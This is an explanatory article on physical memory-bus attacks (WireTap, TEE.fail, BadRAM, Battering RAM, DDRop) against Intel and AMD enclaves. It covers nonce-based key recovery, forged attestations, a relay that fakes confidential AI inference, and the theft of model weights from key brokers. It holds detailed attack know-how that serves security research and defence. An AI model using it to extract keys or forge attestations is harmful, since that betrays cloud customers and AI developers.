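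Anyone who has the message and its signature knows h, r, s and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k, so the private key is safe as long as k stays secret. If k leaks, the rest is school algebra. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = h + r·d, and therefore

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n.

As an example with small numbers, let n = 23, h = 4, r = 9 and the private key d = 7. In a real signature r depends on k, but here it is given. The signer picks k = 5. Then h + r·d = 4 + 63 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. The signer needs an s for which 5·s also leaves a remainder of 21. The answer is s = 18, because 5 × 18 = 90 = 3 × 23 + 21.

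Now suppose an attacker has the signature and learns that k was 5. They compute s·k − h = 90 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. They then look for a d for which 9·d leaves the same remainder, and find d = 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 = 2 × 23 + 17. They have the private key after one signature and can sign anything with it.

In practice n and k are typically 256 bits long, so nobody can find k by trying every value. But software doesn't use k all at once. To multiply the curve point by k quickly, it cuts k into short groups of bits and prepares a table with one entry for each value a group can take. It then goes through the groups in order and fetches the matching entry for each. With groups of two bits, the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. The toy case would look like this:

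k = 5 = 00 01 01 in binary

entries fetched: 0, 1, 1

k = 0 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 1 = 5.

Anyone who knows which table entries the software fetched can reconstruct k. A constant-time routine tries to prevent this by reading the whole table each time and keeping only the entry it needs. But if that entry is written to memory, its ciphertext depends on which entry it was.

The curve point is public, so the attacker can calculate every value in the table. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for these values and used it to identify each entry that the signing routine fetched. If a 256-bit k is cut into groups of four bits, the attacker has to identify one of 16 entries 64 times, which is far easier than guessing one number out of 2²⁵⁶. Anyone can check the recovered private key by calculating its public key and comparing it with the one in the certificate.

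### WireTap

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced WireTap, the first of the two key-stealing attacks, on 30 September 2025. The team sought the Quoting Enclave's attestation key on an Intel server with DDR4 memory and a third-generation Xeon processor.

The interposer cost less than $1,000 using second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Cheap equipment cannot easily keep up with a server's memory, so the team slowed the memory traffic before recording it. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, they then took control of the enclave and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel explained that the method relied on a dictionary of ciphertexts.

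*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reports that quotes forged with the stolen key passed the checks in Intel's verification software. A relying party that followed Intel's procedure would have had no reason to doubt them.

WireTap covered only SGX on one older generation of Xeon, which might have reassured owners of newer servers. TDX became generally available with later processors that use DDR5, and it was unclear whether cheap equipment could record this faster memory. The same research group answered that question four weeks later.

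### TEE.fail on Intel servers

Chuang and colleagues recorded DDR5 traffic with old logic analysers that were not designed for it. They believe theirs was the first ciphertext attack on any system with DDR5 memory.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a more powerful key, the PCK, on which attestation for both SGX and TDX depends. The Provisioning Certification Enclave holds this key and has the same memory encryption as any other SGX enclave. They recovered k and then the PCK by watching the enclave produce a single signature.

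An attacker with the PCK could certify their own attestation keys and forge attestations even for a processor with no enclave. One machine's PCK does not reveal those of other machines, but an attacker needs only one, because a relying party that accepts any genuine Intel server will accept forgeries made with that key.

The server whose key was extracted also had every fix Intel had released. Intel gives each server a status that relying parties can check, and this one would have passed the strictest version of that check, which accepts only the best status, "UpToDate". Many earlier attacks on enclaves depended on flaws that Intel later fixed, so a careful customer could stay safe by refusing outdated machines, but that precaution doesn't protect against this attack.

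Intel says the attack applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Together with the third-generation Xeon in WireTap, these cover every generation on which Intel has widely offered TDX, and several years of servers with SGX.

### Ciphertext hiding and the AMD experiment

By then, AMD had introduced ciphertext hiding in its EPYC 9005 processors, based on the Zen 5 design, to counter ciphertext attacks by hypervisors. The operator has to enable it in the hypervisor. AMD engineer Kalra explains in *Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding feature support* that a host that then tries to read a virtual machine's private memory gets a constant value instead of the ciphertext, so it can no longer see whether the memory has changed.

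AMD's bulletin *SNPeek*, named after the research toolkit it covers, lists ciphertext hiding as a mitigation for this kind of leak. That is fair for the software attacks in question, because CIPHERLEAKS and its successors relied on the hypervisor being able to read ciphertext, and ciphertext hiding prevents that.

But the real ciphertext still crosses the bus, so someone with an interposer can see the same ciphertext the hypervisor used to see. Chuang and colleagues tested this on a Zen 5 server and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code while it ran in a confidential virtual machine.

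Longer encryption keys would not have prevented this either. AMD's first confidential virtual machines used 128-bit memory encryption, and AMD has since moved to 256 bits, which makes the key harder to find. But an attacker using a dictionary attack doesn't need the key, only to recognise the same ciphertext when it appears again.

The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. The keys belonged to software running inside the virtual machine, and AMD's Secure Processor signs attestations with a different key. An attacker who steals a customer's signing key can impersonate that customer's service, which may be disastrous for the customer, but cannot use the key to pass off a fake machine as a genuine AMD enclave. AMD acknowledged that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data on a running machine.

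### Why the attacker also needs the operating system

Each of these attacks required control of the operating system as well as an interposer. Enclaves are meant to protect against an attacker who controls the operating system.

One reason is that a server spreads its data over many memory modules. Intel requires at least eight for a server to run SGX or TDX. With DDR5, that makes 16 separate channels, and Chuang and colleagues could watch only one. They worked out how the processor assigns addresses to modules, then changed the operating system to put the important enclave pages on the module they were watching.

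The cache is a second obstacle, as it was for Membuster. A signing routine repeatedly uses a small amount of data, most of which would normally stay inside the processor. Chuang and colleagues had to force that data out to memory, where the interposer could capture it.

Chuang and colleagues also needed to know what the enclave was doing at each moment, because only a few of the many reads and writes on a busy memory bus concern the secret number k. An operating system can interrupt an enclave at chosen points, even though it cannot read what is inside. The researchers used these interrupts to control the enclave's progress and to start recording at the right time.

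The attacks need both physical access and administrative rights. Lee and colleagues suggested in 2019 that cloud companies give these to different people, which helps protect against one dishonest employee but not against the company itself.

### Cost and likelihood

Chuang and colleagues call the older figure of $170,000 a vast overestimate of what bus listening costs. This is a little unfair to Lee and colleagues, who gave $170,000 as the purchase price of one high-end analyser and listed two others available to rent for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. A motivated insider could probably have afforded the equipment in 2019.

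Lee and colleagues recorded all the addresses on the bus for up to 16 seconds, at about 4 gigabytes per second, and searched the recording afterwards. The cheaper attacks need much less storage because the attacker can pause the enclave and start recording just before a signature. That is probably part of the reason old analysers were good enough.

The $1,000 covers only equipment, not the skilled work of finding out how Intel's processors arrange their memory and where the signing routine exposes its table. But much of that work has to be done only once for each type of processor. The price is therefore good evidence that money will not stop an attacker who has access to a server, but weaker evidence that any hobbyist could repeat the attack without help.

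The three experiments took place under research conditions, on machines that the researchers controlled, so they do not show how often anyone listens to enclave memory in practice. A lack of known victims would not show that it is rare, because listening leaves the data unchanged and the server's attestations valid. The victim might find out only if someone opened the case and noticed the interposer.

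The risk also depends greatly on where the server is. Goodin describes the physical and supply-chain protections at large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust, which makes an attack like TEE.fail considerably harder there. But customers often cannot check that their server is in such a building. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin.

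## Experiments that alter what memory returns

An attacker who observes the memory bus learns only the secrets that a program leaks through its memory addresses or repeated ciphertext. Changing what memory returns makes the attacker much less dependent on the program. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and several partner institutions built three attacks that do this. Processor makers could block the first, BadRAM, with firmware checks. Battering RAM got around those checks, and DDRop later worked on DDR5 memory, where Battering RAM's method is impractical.

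In all three experiments, the processor gets back ciphertext that it produced itself. The ciphertext decrypts properly, but the data belongs to someone else or is out of date, and the processor cannot detect this. None of the experiments breaks the encryption or finds a key.

### BadRAM

Every memory module has a small configuration chip that stores the module's capacity and other settings. A server reads the chip at startup to find out how much memory it has. In BadRAM, the attacker changes the stored capacity so that the module appears larger than it is. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* calls the extra addresses "ghost" regions. They have no storage of their own and lead to storage that is already in use under another address, which is called aliasing.

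Consider a toy module with eight storage cells, numbered 0 to 7, that reports having sixteen. The processor uses addresses 0 to 15, which take four binary digits, but the module can act only on the last three:

address 3 = 0011 → cell 011

address 11 = 1011 → cell 011.

Suppose a customer's confidential virtual machine owns address 3. If the hypervisor requests address 3, the processor checks SEV-SNP's ownership table and refuses. But address 11, which leads to the same memory cell, has its own entry in the table, and that entry may list it as the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can then request address 11, pass the check and reach the customer's cell. The check works as designed, but it applies to addresses, so it protects the cell only if no other address leads there.

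The hypervisor can still read only ciphertext in that cell, but it can copy the ciphertext and put it back after the customer's machine has written something newer. When the customer's machine next reads address 3, the key and the address are both correct, so the old ciphertext decrypts to the old value. *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on BadRAM, explains that the weaker encryption on large servers is safe only with strong access control, which an alias bypasses.

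The researchers used this to forge attestations. As Asad and colleagues explain, the AMD Secure Processor keeps each virtual machine's measurement in an encrypted page of memory. The ownership table marks that page as unchangeable, but an attacker can still change it through an alias. The attacker can save a genuine virtual machine's encrypted measurement and write it over a modified machine's. The Secure Processor then signs a report that describes the genuine machine. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers said they could use equipment costing less than $10 to fake reports and put a backdoor into any virtual machine protected by AMD's technology.

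*Rogue Memory*, a public summary of BadRAM, reports that early SGX was almost immune to the attack because its counter tree, which Intel later dropped, detected both altered and outdated data.

### Checks at startup

*Rogue Memory* recommends that processors not trust a module's description of itself and that they check for aliases at every boot. Intel already did this for TDX and for SGX on large servers. AMD had no such check and issued firmware updates to add one. Asad and colleagues report that an AMD attestation now includes whether the check was completed, so a relying party can refuse a server that has not run it.

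AMD's rule that physical attacks are out of scope has had at least one exception. It rated BadRAM as medium severity but still treated it as a flaw to be fixed, even though the attack usually requires someone to handle the memory module. One likely reason is that a firmware update could fix the problem easily. Another is that the attack does not always need physical access. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes a later version that creates aliases on consumer PCs using only a script, because many modules let software rewrite the configuration chip.

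A startup check works well against BadRAM because the false capacity is already there when the server starts. But the check can only show that no aliases exist when it runs.

### Battering RAM

Battering RAM, announced on 30 September 2025, creates its aliases after the check has finished. The attacker places an interposer between the processor and a memory module. While the server starts, the interposer passes every signal through unchanged, so the firmware finds nothing wrong. The interposer later alters some of the address signals, so that two addresses that used to lead to different storage lead to the same place. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, calls this "runtime memory aliasing".

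KU Leuven says that the interposer costs less than 50 euros, that the attack leaves no trace, and that the flaw can't easily be fixed because it is in the hardware architecture.

On AMD servers, Battering RAM revived an attack that the firmware update had blocked. The attacker could again replace the measurement of a modified virtual machine with that of a genuine one, so the modified machine would pass attestation.

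The result on Intel servers was worse, because the researchers could read and change the unencrypted contents of SGX enclaves. Intel acknowledged that an attacker could also use the method to target SGX attestation keys.

### Why one shared key made SGX worse off

The difference comes from how the two designs assign encryption keys. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, while SGX on large servers uses one key, K, for every enclave on the machine. Suppose a victim's enclave has stored a secret:

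ciphertext = E(K, address, secret).

An attacker who controls the server can also run their own enclave. The address is an input to the encryption, so their enclave has to occupy the same physical address that the victim used. The attacker can arrange this because they control the operating system, which decides where enclaves go in physical memory. They save the ciphertext while the victim is at that address, and put it back through an alias once their own enclave is there. When their enclave reads the address, the processor decrypts the line with K, as it would for any enclave, and returns the secret.

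On an AMD server, the processor would decrypt the same line with the key of the attacker's virtual machine, and the result would be noise.

The shared key also lets the attacker choose data that the victim's enclave reads. When the attacker's enclave writes data, the resulting ciphertext is valid for the victim's enclave at the same address.

SGX's marker bit doesn't help here, because the attacker's program is also an enclave and its data carries the same mark. Intel's engineers had relied on the check at startup to cover this case.

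Separate keys gave AMD's customers limited protection. They stopped an attacker from directly reading a running virtual machine, but a customer who trusts a forged attestation will send their secrets to the modified virtual machine, where the attacker can get them without decrypting anyone else's memory.

Intel recommended an optional integrity mode to defend against aliases, but the third-generation Xeon servers that the researchers had attacked don't offer it. Owners of those servers could only buy newer machines or guard the old ones better.

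### DDRop and writes that disappear

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which sends commands and addresses in a different format. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this format makes the earlier aliasing methods impractical, so in DDRop they dropped writes instead of altering addresses.

A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and sends an alert so that the processor can respond. The DDRop interposer deliberately causes an error in a write command and blocks the alert. The module discards the command, and the processor carries on as if the write had succeeded.

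The missing guarantee is freshness. In the bank balance example, the write that should replace 500 with 50 never takes effect, so the enclave still reads 500. The key and address are right, and the data is exactly what the enclave once stored there.

A tag wouldn't reveal the discarded write either. *SecDDR* (2022) explains that TDX can store the tag in the module's error-correction chips. A module that discards a write would then keep the old tag along with the old data. The attacker doesn't need to copy the old line, because it never left the module.

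To be useful, the attack has to remove particular writes at particular moments, because losing writes at random would mostly crash programs. The attacker therefore needs control of the hypervisor and the server's firmware as well as an interposer.

The Hacker News reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5. It is also the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks on such systems could only read data.

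### Old data in place of a page table

Page tables translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into physical addresses, so whoever controls the tables decides which memory the machine can reach. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls them. With TDX, trusted Intel firmware called the TDX module controls them instead. It keeps each virtual machine's tables in memory and encrypts them with that machine's key.

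The host still has to supply the memory for these tables. When it provides a new page, the TDX module first overwrites the old contents with empty entries, which don't point to any memory.

DDRop drops writes to memory. The attacker first runs their own confidential virtual machine and has it write chosen data to a page. When that page becomes part of the same machine's page tables, the dropped writes leave the old data in place. Because the key and the address have not changed, the data decrypts to exactly what the attacker wrote, and the processor treats it as page table entries.

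With these entries, the attacker's virtual machine can map its memory onto any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this step as fully deterministic. It requires no bug in the victim's software and no action by the victim.

If an attacker's virtual machine reaches a victim's memory, it reads only noise, because TDX encrypts each machine's memory with a different key. Anything the attacker writes there also turns into noise when the processor decrypts it for the victim, and De Meulemeester and colleagues found a use for that noise.

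### Switching a victim into debug mode

Intel provides a debug mode for developers, in which the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's unencrypted memory through the TDX module. Virtual machines that handle real data run with this mode off, and a relying party should check that it is off before sending secrets. The setting is a single bit in the control data that the TDX module keeps for each virtual machine.

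Using the false page table entries, the attacker overwrites the part of the victim's control data that contains this bit. The processor encrypts the attacker's data with the attacker's key and later decrypts it with the victim's key, so the result is effectively random. A random bit is 1 half the time, and each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If it fails, the attacker can try again with other data. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

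1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

which is about 97% after five attempts and 99.9% after ten. On average the attacker needs two.

Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor requests the victim's memory through the normal debug interface. The processor decrypts the memory with the right key and returns it, so the attacker doesn't need to learn the key.

The attacker then puts the original control data back, which deterministic encryption makes possible without the victim's key. If the attacker's machine reads the victim's ciphertext, it gets noise, but writing that noise back to the same address reproduces the original ciphertext. The victim continues to run with its attestation status unchanged. A customer who had checked that debug mode was off would have been right at the time, and would see nothing wrong on checking again.

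### Forging a launch measurement

In the other main result on TDX, the attacker starts their own virtual machine instead of targeting a victim's, and can put any backdoor they like in its software. The TDX module measures the software as usual and stores the correct measurement in the machine's control data. A relying party would compare this measurement with the value it expects and refuse to deal with the machine.

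But the TDX module encrypts that control data with the key of the attacker's own virtual machine, so the attacker's machine can use the false page table entries to write exactly the values it wants. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the machine next requested an attestation report, the TDX module produced a valid one containing the false measurement.

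TEE.fail also made forged attestations possible, but it did so by stealing the key that certifies them, whereas DDRop steals no keys. In DDRop, genuine Intel software on a genuine server signs a report in which only the measurement is false, so every signature in the chain is valid when the relying party checks it.

This method works only on a server fitted with the interposer, whereas a stolen key works anywhere. That requirement does little to stop an operator who wants to collect customers' secrets on that server.

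### What cryptographic integrity stops

TDX has two protection modes. The default, logical integrity, stores only the bit that marks a line as enclave memory. This bit keeps the hypervisor out but doesn't distinguish between confidential virtual machines, so writes by the attacker's virtual machine pass the check. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds to each line what Intel describes as a 29-bit integrity value, a tag that depends on the key. A corrupted line would pass by chance about once in several hundred million attempts.

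De Meulemeester and colleagues give different results for the two modes:

| Action by the attacker | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Plant old data in the page tables of their own virtual machine | Works | Works |
| Corrupt another virtual machine's memory or control data | Works | Blocked |
| Switch a victim into debug mode and read its memory | Works, with a 50% chance per attempt | Blocked |
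| Forge the launch measurement of their own virtual machine | Works | Works |

The stronger mode blocks attacks that cross from one key to another. When the attacker's machine writes over a victim's control data, it leaves a tag made with the wrong key. The processor detects the mismatch when it next reads the line for the victim, before the garbled data can act as a debug setting.

In this mode, checking tags doesn't block attacks that use only one key, because the processor can't tell how old a line of memory is. The old data in the page table has a correct tag because the attacker's own virtual machine wrote it there earlier. The forged measurement also has a correct tag.

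Intel's advice to use cryptographic integrity against aliasing therefore has some value against DDRop as well. It protects virtual machines that are already running from the most direct way of reading their memory. But a customer about to send data to a new virtual machine relies on the measurement, which an attacker can forge in either mode. Cryptographic integrity also doesn't stop someone from listening to the bus, since the tag doesn't prevent ciphertext from repeating.

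### The effect on AMD

DDRop has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP than on TDX, according to SC Media. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that it can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, but they report forged attestations only for TDX. The earlier BadRAM attack defeated AMD's attestation, while Intel's startup check protected TDX.

The attack uses the commands a hypervisor issues to move protected memory. A cloud provider has ordinary reasons to move a page, such as freeing a block of memory. When the hypervisor requests a move, the processor copies the page to its new location. If the interposer drops those writes, the new location keeps its old contents. An attacker who has arranged for those contents to be an earlier version of the page can make the virtual machine revert to outdated data.

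SEV-SNP's ownership table can't detect this because the hypervisor has followed the proper procedure and the table correctly records who owns the page. The table protects against outdated data only if the memory module stores what the processor sends.

The effect is smaller probably in part because AMD has nothing quite like TDX's protected page tables. Asad and colleagues explain that on AMD servers the hypervisor controls this level of address translation itself, and the processor checks each result against the ownership table. An attacker who controls the hypervisor gains little by planting false entries in tables that the hypervisor can already edit.

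This should not reassure AMD's customers too much, because other researchers have attacked AMD processors using software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that discards the writes setting up the ownership table. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another that makes the Secure Processor read outdated data.

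### How Intel and AMD replied

De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. SC Media reports that both companies acknowledged the findings and replied that the attack falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. There is no simple software patch. A startup check would not help, since the interposer can behave normally until the check is over.

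This reply does not adequately address the forged measurement. The person deceived by the forgery may be on another continent, unable to find out who has opened the server. After DDRop, the measurement in a valid TDX report can be trusted only if nobody has tampered with the memory bus, and the report doesn't show whether anyone has.

### Altering memory compared with listening to it

Altering memory turned out to be cheaper than listening to it:

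| Attack | Method | Memory | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Alters | DDR4 and DDR5 | Less than $10 |
| Battering RAM | Alters | DDR4 | Less than €50 |
| DDRop | Alters | DDR5 | $159 |
| WireTap | Listens | DDR4 | Less than $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Listens | DDR5 | Less than $1,000 |

An attacker who only redirects or blocks signals needs little more than fast switches, while one who listens needs an analyser to record very fast signals and search them afterwards. The figure for DDRop is the cost of parts per unit in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research. The research was surely the expensive part, but the group has published its designs and software, so anyone who copies the attack can skip much of that work.

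TEE.fail only listens, which leaves the contents of memory unchanged, but it had to slow the memory bus so that old analysers could keep up, and an operator might notice the slow server. DDRop runs at full speed on a compact board, but its alterations could expose it. A mistake could crash the victim's machine, and in cryptographic integrity mode an attempt to corrupt another machine triggers an error. If all goes well, the attacker restores the original data, and the only evidence left is the board inside the case.

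The methods also differ in what they obtain. A listener gets data that a program handles in recognisable pieces, such as a signing key, and must study each program to find where it handles them. Battering RAM on SGX and DDRop on TDX in its default mode can expose everything in the victim's memory, whatever program is running. Careful programming can reduce what a listener learns, but it can't stop the processor from exposing a machine's memory in debug mode.

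## What broken enclaves did to working services

When an attacker breaks one enclave, the damage depends mostly on what that enclave held. If a hospital's confidential virtual machine holds only the hospital's own records, an attacker who reads its memory gets those records, but enclaves on other servers stay safe.

Some services give every enclave the same key, so that any server can handle any request. An attacker who reads that key on one machine can decrypt the whole network's data.

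The damage spreads furthest if the attacker steals an attestation key or a PCK, because computers with no enclave can then pass as genuine, even to services that never used the compromised machine.

A rough calculation shows how much a shared key adds to the risk. Suppose a network has 100 servers, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. If every server has its own key, a customer whose data is on one server faces a 1% risk. If all the servers share a key, the customer is exposed when any of them falls:

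1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In a network that anyone can join, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a server to fall, because they can bring their own.

The teams behind WireTap and TEE.fail worked out what their attacks would do to five services that rely on enclaves:

| Service | Attack | What the service uses enclaves for | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | WireTap | Running private programs for a blockchain | Encryption keys held in enclaves |
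| Crust | WireTap | Checking that operators store the files they are paid to store | False proofs of storage |
| Secret Network | WireTap and TEE.fail | Running private programs on a blockchain | The network's master key |
| BuilderNet | TEE.fail | Arranging confidential Ethereum transactions into blocks | Secrets that the service gives to its servers |
| dstack | TEE.fail | Running ordinary applications, including AI models, in confidential virtual machines | Valid attestations for applications running without an enclave |

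These were research demonstrations, and the researchers extracted the keys from servers of their own. A dishonest operator would be in the same position.

### One key for a whole network

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers whose owners don't have to trust one another. Each computer repeats the same calculations and checks that its result matches the others. Secret Network encrypts the data in those calculations, so every participating enclave needs the same master key.

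A new server joins by presenting an attestation. The network then sends it the master key, encrypted so that only the new server's enclave should be able to open it. The encryption uses a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The enclave has a private number a and publishes a·G, where G is a fixed public point on a curve. The sender has a private number b and publishes b·G. Both can then compute the same secret:

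a·(b·G) = b·(a·G).

An outsider who sees only a·G and b·G cannot feasibly compute the shared secret, but an attacker who learns a from the memory bus can compute it as the enclave does and decrypt the message containing the master key. Chuang and colleagues recovered Secret's master key this way. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could also register a fake server, which would receive the master key like any other server.

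The encrypted transactions are public and permanent, so whoever has the master key can read old ones as well as new ones. Replacing the key protects only later transactions.

Goodin reports that after WireTap, Secret stopped accepting new servers and limited the network to a list of known, trusted ones. This keeps out strangers with forged attestations, but it doesn't stop an operator already on the list from reading the key on their own machine.

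On the day researchers announced WireTap, Phala (2025) said it would shut down its SGX servers and move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. It reported no evidence of a compromise and described the networks in the study as "potential victims". Only a fixed group of approved servers held Phala's master key, and no server had joined the group since the network began.

That is a good answer for the master key, but Phala's statement is less clear about workers, the ordinary servers that run customers' programs. Phala said arbitrary SGX machines could not join the network, yet it also announced it would stop admitting new SGX workers. A fake worker could harm the customers whose programs it ran even if it never got the master key.

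Phala also described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks", which TEE.fail disproved four weeks later. In its reply, Phala (2025) relied on the guards and cameras at the data centres it used, and on a scheme for tying each server to a known location. It acknowledged that an attestation doesn't show where a program runs or who can touch the machine.

Crust, a network that pays operators to store files, uses enclaves to check that the files are there rather than to keep data secret. An operator who can forge the enclave's reports can collect payment for files they have deleted. Customers might not find out until they try to retrieve their files.

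### False members of BuilderNet

Ethereum transactions wait until a "builder" arranges them into a block. Someone who sees a large purchase coming can front-run it by buying first, letting the purchase push up the price, and then selling at a profit. BuilderNet runs its building software in TDX virtual machines so that the operators can't see pending transactions.

Goodin reports that a dishonest operator with a forged attestation could join BuilderNet and receive its configuration secrets, which would let the operator decrypt confidential transactions and access the wallet that pays validators, the participants who confirm blocks. The operator could then front-run customers by placing profitable trades just before theirs. The operator could plausibly claim the timing was luck, because the attestation would indicate that the operator could not see their transactions.

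This attack doesn't require breaking into any of BuilderNet's machines. The service would send its secrets to the false member even if all its honest servers were in well-guarded buildings.

### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also showed that an AI chat service could appear to run in an enclave while processing conversations in the clear. A customer of such a service expects two attestations, a TDX quote for the host machine and a report from the NVIDIA GPU. The stolen Intel key lets the operator forge the quote. The researchers had no NVIDIA signing key, so they used a genuine report from another GPU.

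The relay works like this:

1. The customer sends a random number to the chat service and expects to see it in both attestations.
2. The operator runs the service on an ordinary machine, and signs a false TDX quote containing the number.
3. The operator passes the same number to a genuine GPU elsewhere that has confidential computing switched on.
4. That GPU signs a true report about itself, including the number.
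5. The operator sends both documents to the customer, whose checks succeed.

The random number proves that the GPU's report is new, but not that it came from the GPU handling the conversation. The report didn't identify the host machine, so the customer couldn't tell that the two documents described different computers. The operator could read every prompt and answer.

This gap matters less when the quote is genuine. The quote identifies the software in the confidential virtual machine, and the customer can inspect that software to confirm that it sends data only to a GPU it has checked. If the quote is forged, the customer has no assurance about which software is running.

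If the GPU's report had identified the processor it was attached to, the customer could have compared the report with the quote. The attacker would then have had to steal a key from a server that had such a GPU. This would have made the fraud harder, but a dishonest operator who owned such a server could still have committed it.

### Model weights and the key broker

AI developers increasingly want to run their models on other companies' machines without giving away the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The developer sends out encrypted weights, and a program called a key broker releases the decryption key only to approved enclaves.

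An enclave requests a single-use random challenge from the broker. It then returns an attestation containing the challenge, the measurement of its software, and a newly created public "transport key". If the attestation passes the broker's checks, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key with the transport key, so only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

Now suppose an attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key makes the same request from an ordinary computer. The broker's checks would go as follows:

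| What the broker checks | Why the forgery passes |
|---|---|
| Signature | The attacker signs with a genuine key |
| Certificates | They lead back to Intel's real root certificate |
| Revocation | Nobody has reported the theft |
| Freshness | The attacker writes the quote after receiving the challenge |
| Software measurement | The attacker copies the approved value |
| GPU report, where required | The attacker relays one from a genuine GPU |

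The attacker also created the transport key and keeps its private half. When the broker encrypts the decryption key with the public half, the attacker can recover the decryption key and decrypt the weights.

This is an inference from how the scheme works and from what the researchers did with stolen keys. None of the demonstrations above took weights from a key broker. The GPU step is the least certain, because a broker could require evidence that ties the GPU to its host. The rest follows directly, and Pogorelec also notes that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker. OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

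OPAQUE's tests don't address this limit. It says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, which is evidence that honest hardware can get the key. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use artificial attestations and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU.

Physical access is a particularly serious problem for this use of enclaves. An OPAQUE executive told Pogorelec that the scheme "protects the model from the customer". That customer may own the server and the building it stands in. Intel and AMD assume that whoever hosts the machine won't tamper with it, but here the host is the one the developer wants to guard against.

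The loss would also be permanent. The developer can tell the broker to refuse further requests, but the attacker would still have any copy of the weights they had already decrypted. Leaked weights can't simply be changed like a leaked password, because replacing a model means training another one.

An attacker may be able to get the weights without stealing the decryption key. A 2024 study, *HyperTheft*, inferred a neural network's weights from changes in the ciphertext of the enclave running it. The attacker was a malicious host that could read the encrypted memory, and it used a second neural network to turn the pattern of changes into weights that behaved like the original's. On newer processors, AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the host from reading the ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it. The study doesn't show that today's largest language models can be copied this way, because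 those models are far larger and much of their computation takes place on GPUs.

### Why forged attestations are hard to spot

Because a stolen key produces valid signatures, a relying party can detect the fraud only from something other than the signature.

The certificate that comes with a quote may help reveal a forgery. Each PCK certificate belongs to one server, so all quotes forged with a stolen PCK carry that server's certificate. A certificate that appears in both Frankfurt and Singapore on the same afternoon, or is used while its server is switched off, should be investigated.

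But a single relying party sees only the quotes sent to it. Intel doesn't see them all either, because relying parties can save its certificates and check quotes themselves. Many quotes from one server aren't suspicious in themselves, since a server can run many enclaves. An attacker who forges only a few quotes and connects from a plausible location will look like any other cloud customer.

Intel can revoke a server's certificate once someone identifies which server's key leaked. Relying parties that download the updated revocation list will reject quotes that depend on that certificate. Revocation works well against a known theft, but it has three weaknesses.

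The theft may stay unknown, since listening to the bus changes nothing that the owner's routine checks would notice.

Revocation also doesn't protect secrets the attacker has already received. A service that released a shared key to a fake enclave has to replace that key everywhere, and may have to treat all the data encrypted with it as public.

The attacker can also start again with another server. The listening equipment is reusable, so the extra cost is mainly the server. Intel could stop this by revoking the certificates of every affected processor generation, but honest customers would then lose attestation on those processors too.

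DDRop is still harder to detect, because the false report comes from the genuine server. The certificate appears in only one place, and even a relying party that knows which server it is dealing with will see nothing unusual.

### Secrets planted in two million prompts

In October 2025, TEE.fail reported no known case of its attack being used in practice. This is weak evidence of safety, because such an attack leaves little trace. A 2026 study tested for leaks by sending AI companies data that nobody had a legitimate reason to use and waiting to see whether anyone used it.

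Moore (2026) reported the results for Dragos, an industrial security company, in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the bait was working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, passwords for remote login, private web addresses and the names of code repositories. The team sent each secret once, to a single provider, so if somebody later used it, the team knew which provider's traffic it had come from.

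*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study that ran from July to November and covered nearly two million prompts. Attackers had stolen data from three hosting providers, starting by mid-July at the latest. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, and the keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

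The bait travelled alongside real customers' prompts, which the attackers almost certainly copied as well. Hackaday reports that two of the breached providers leaked requests marked "Zero Data Retention", a provider's promise not to store a prompt. That promise does not protect against an intruder who copies the prompt on arrival.

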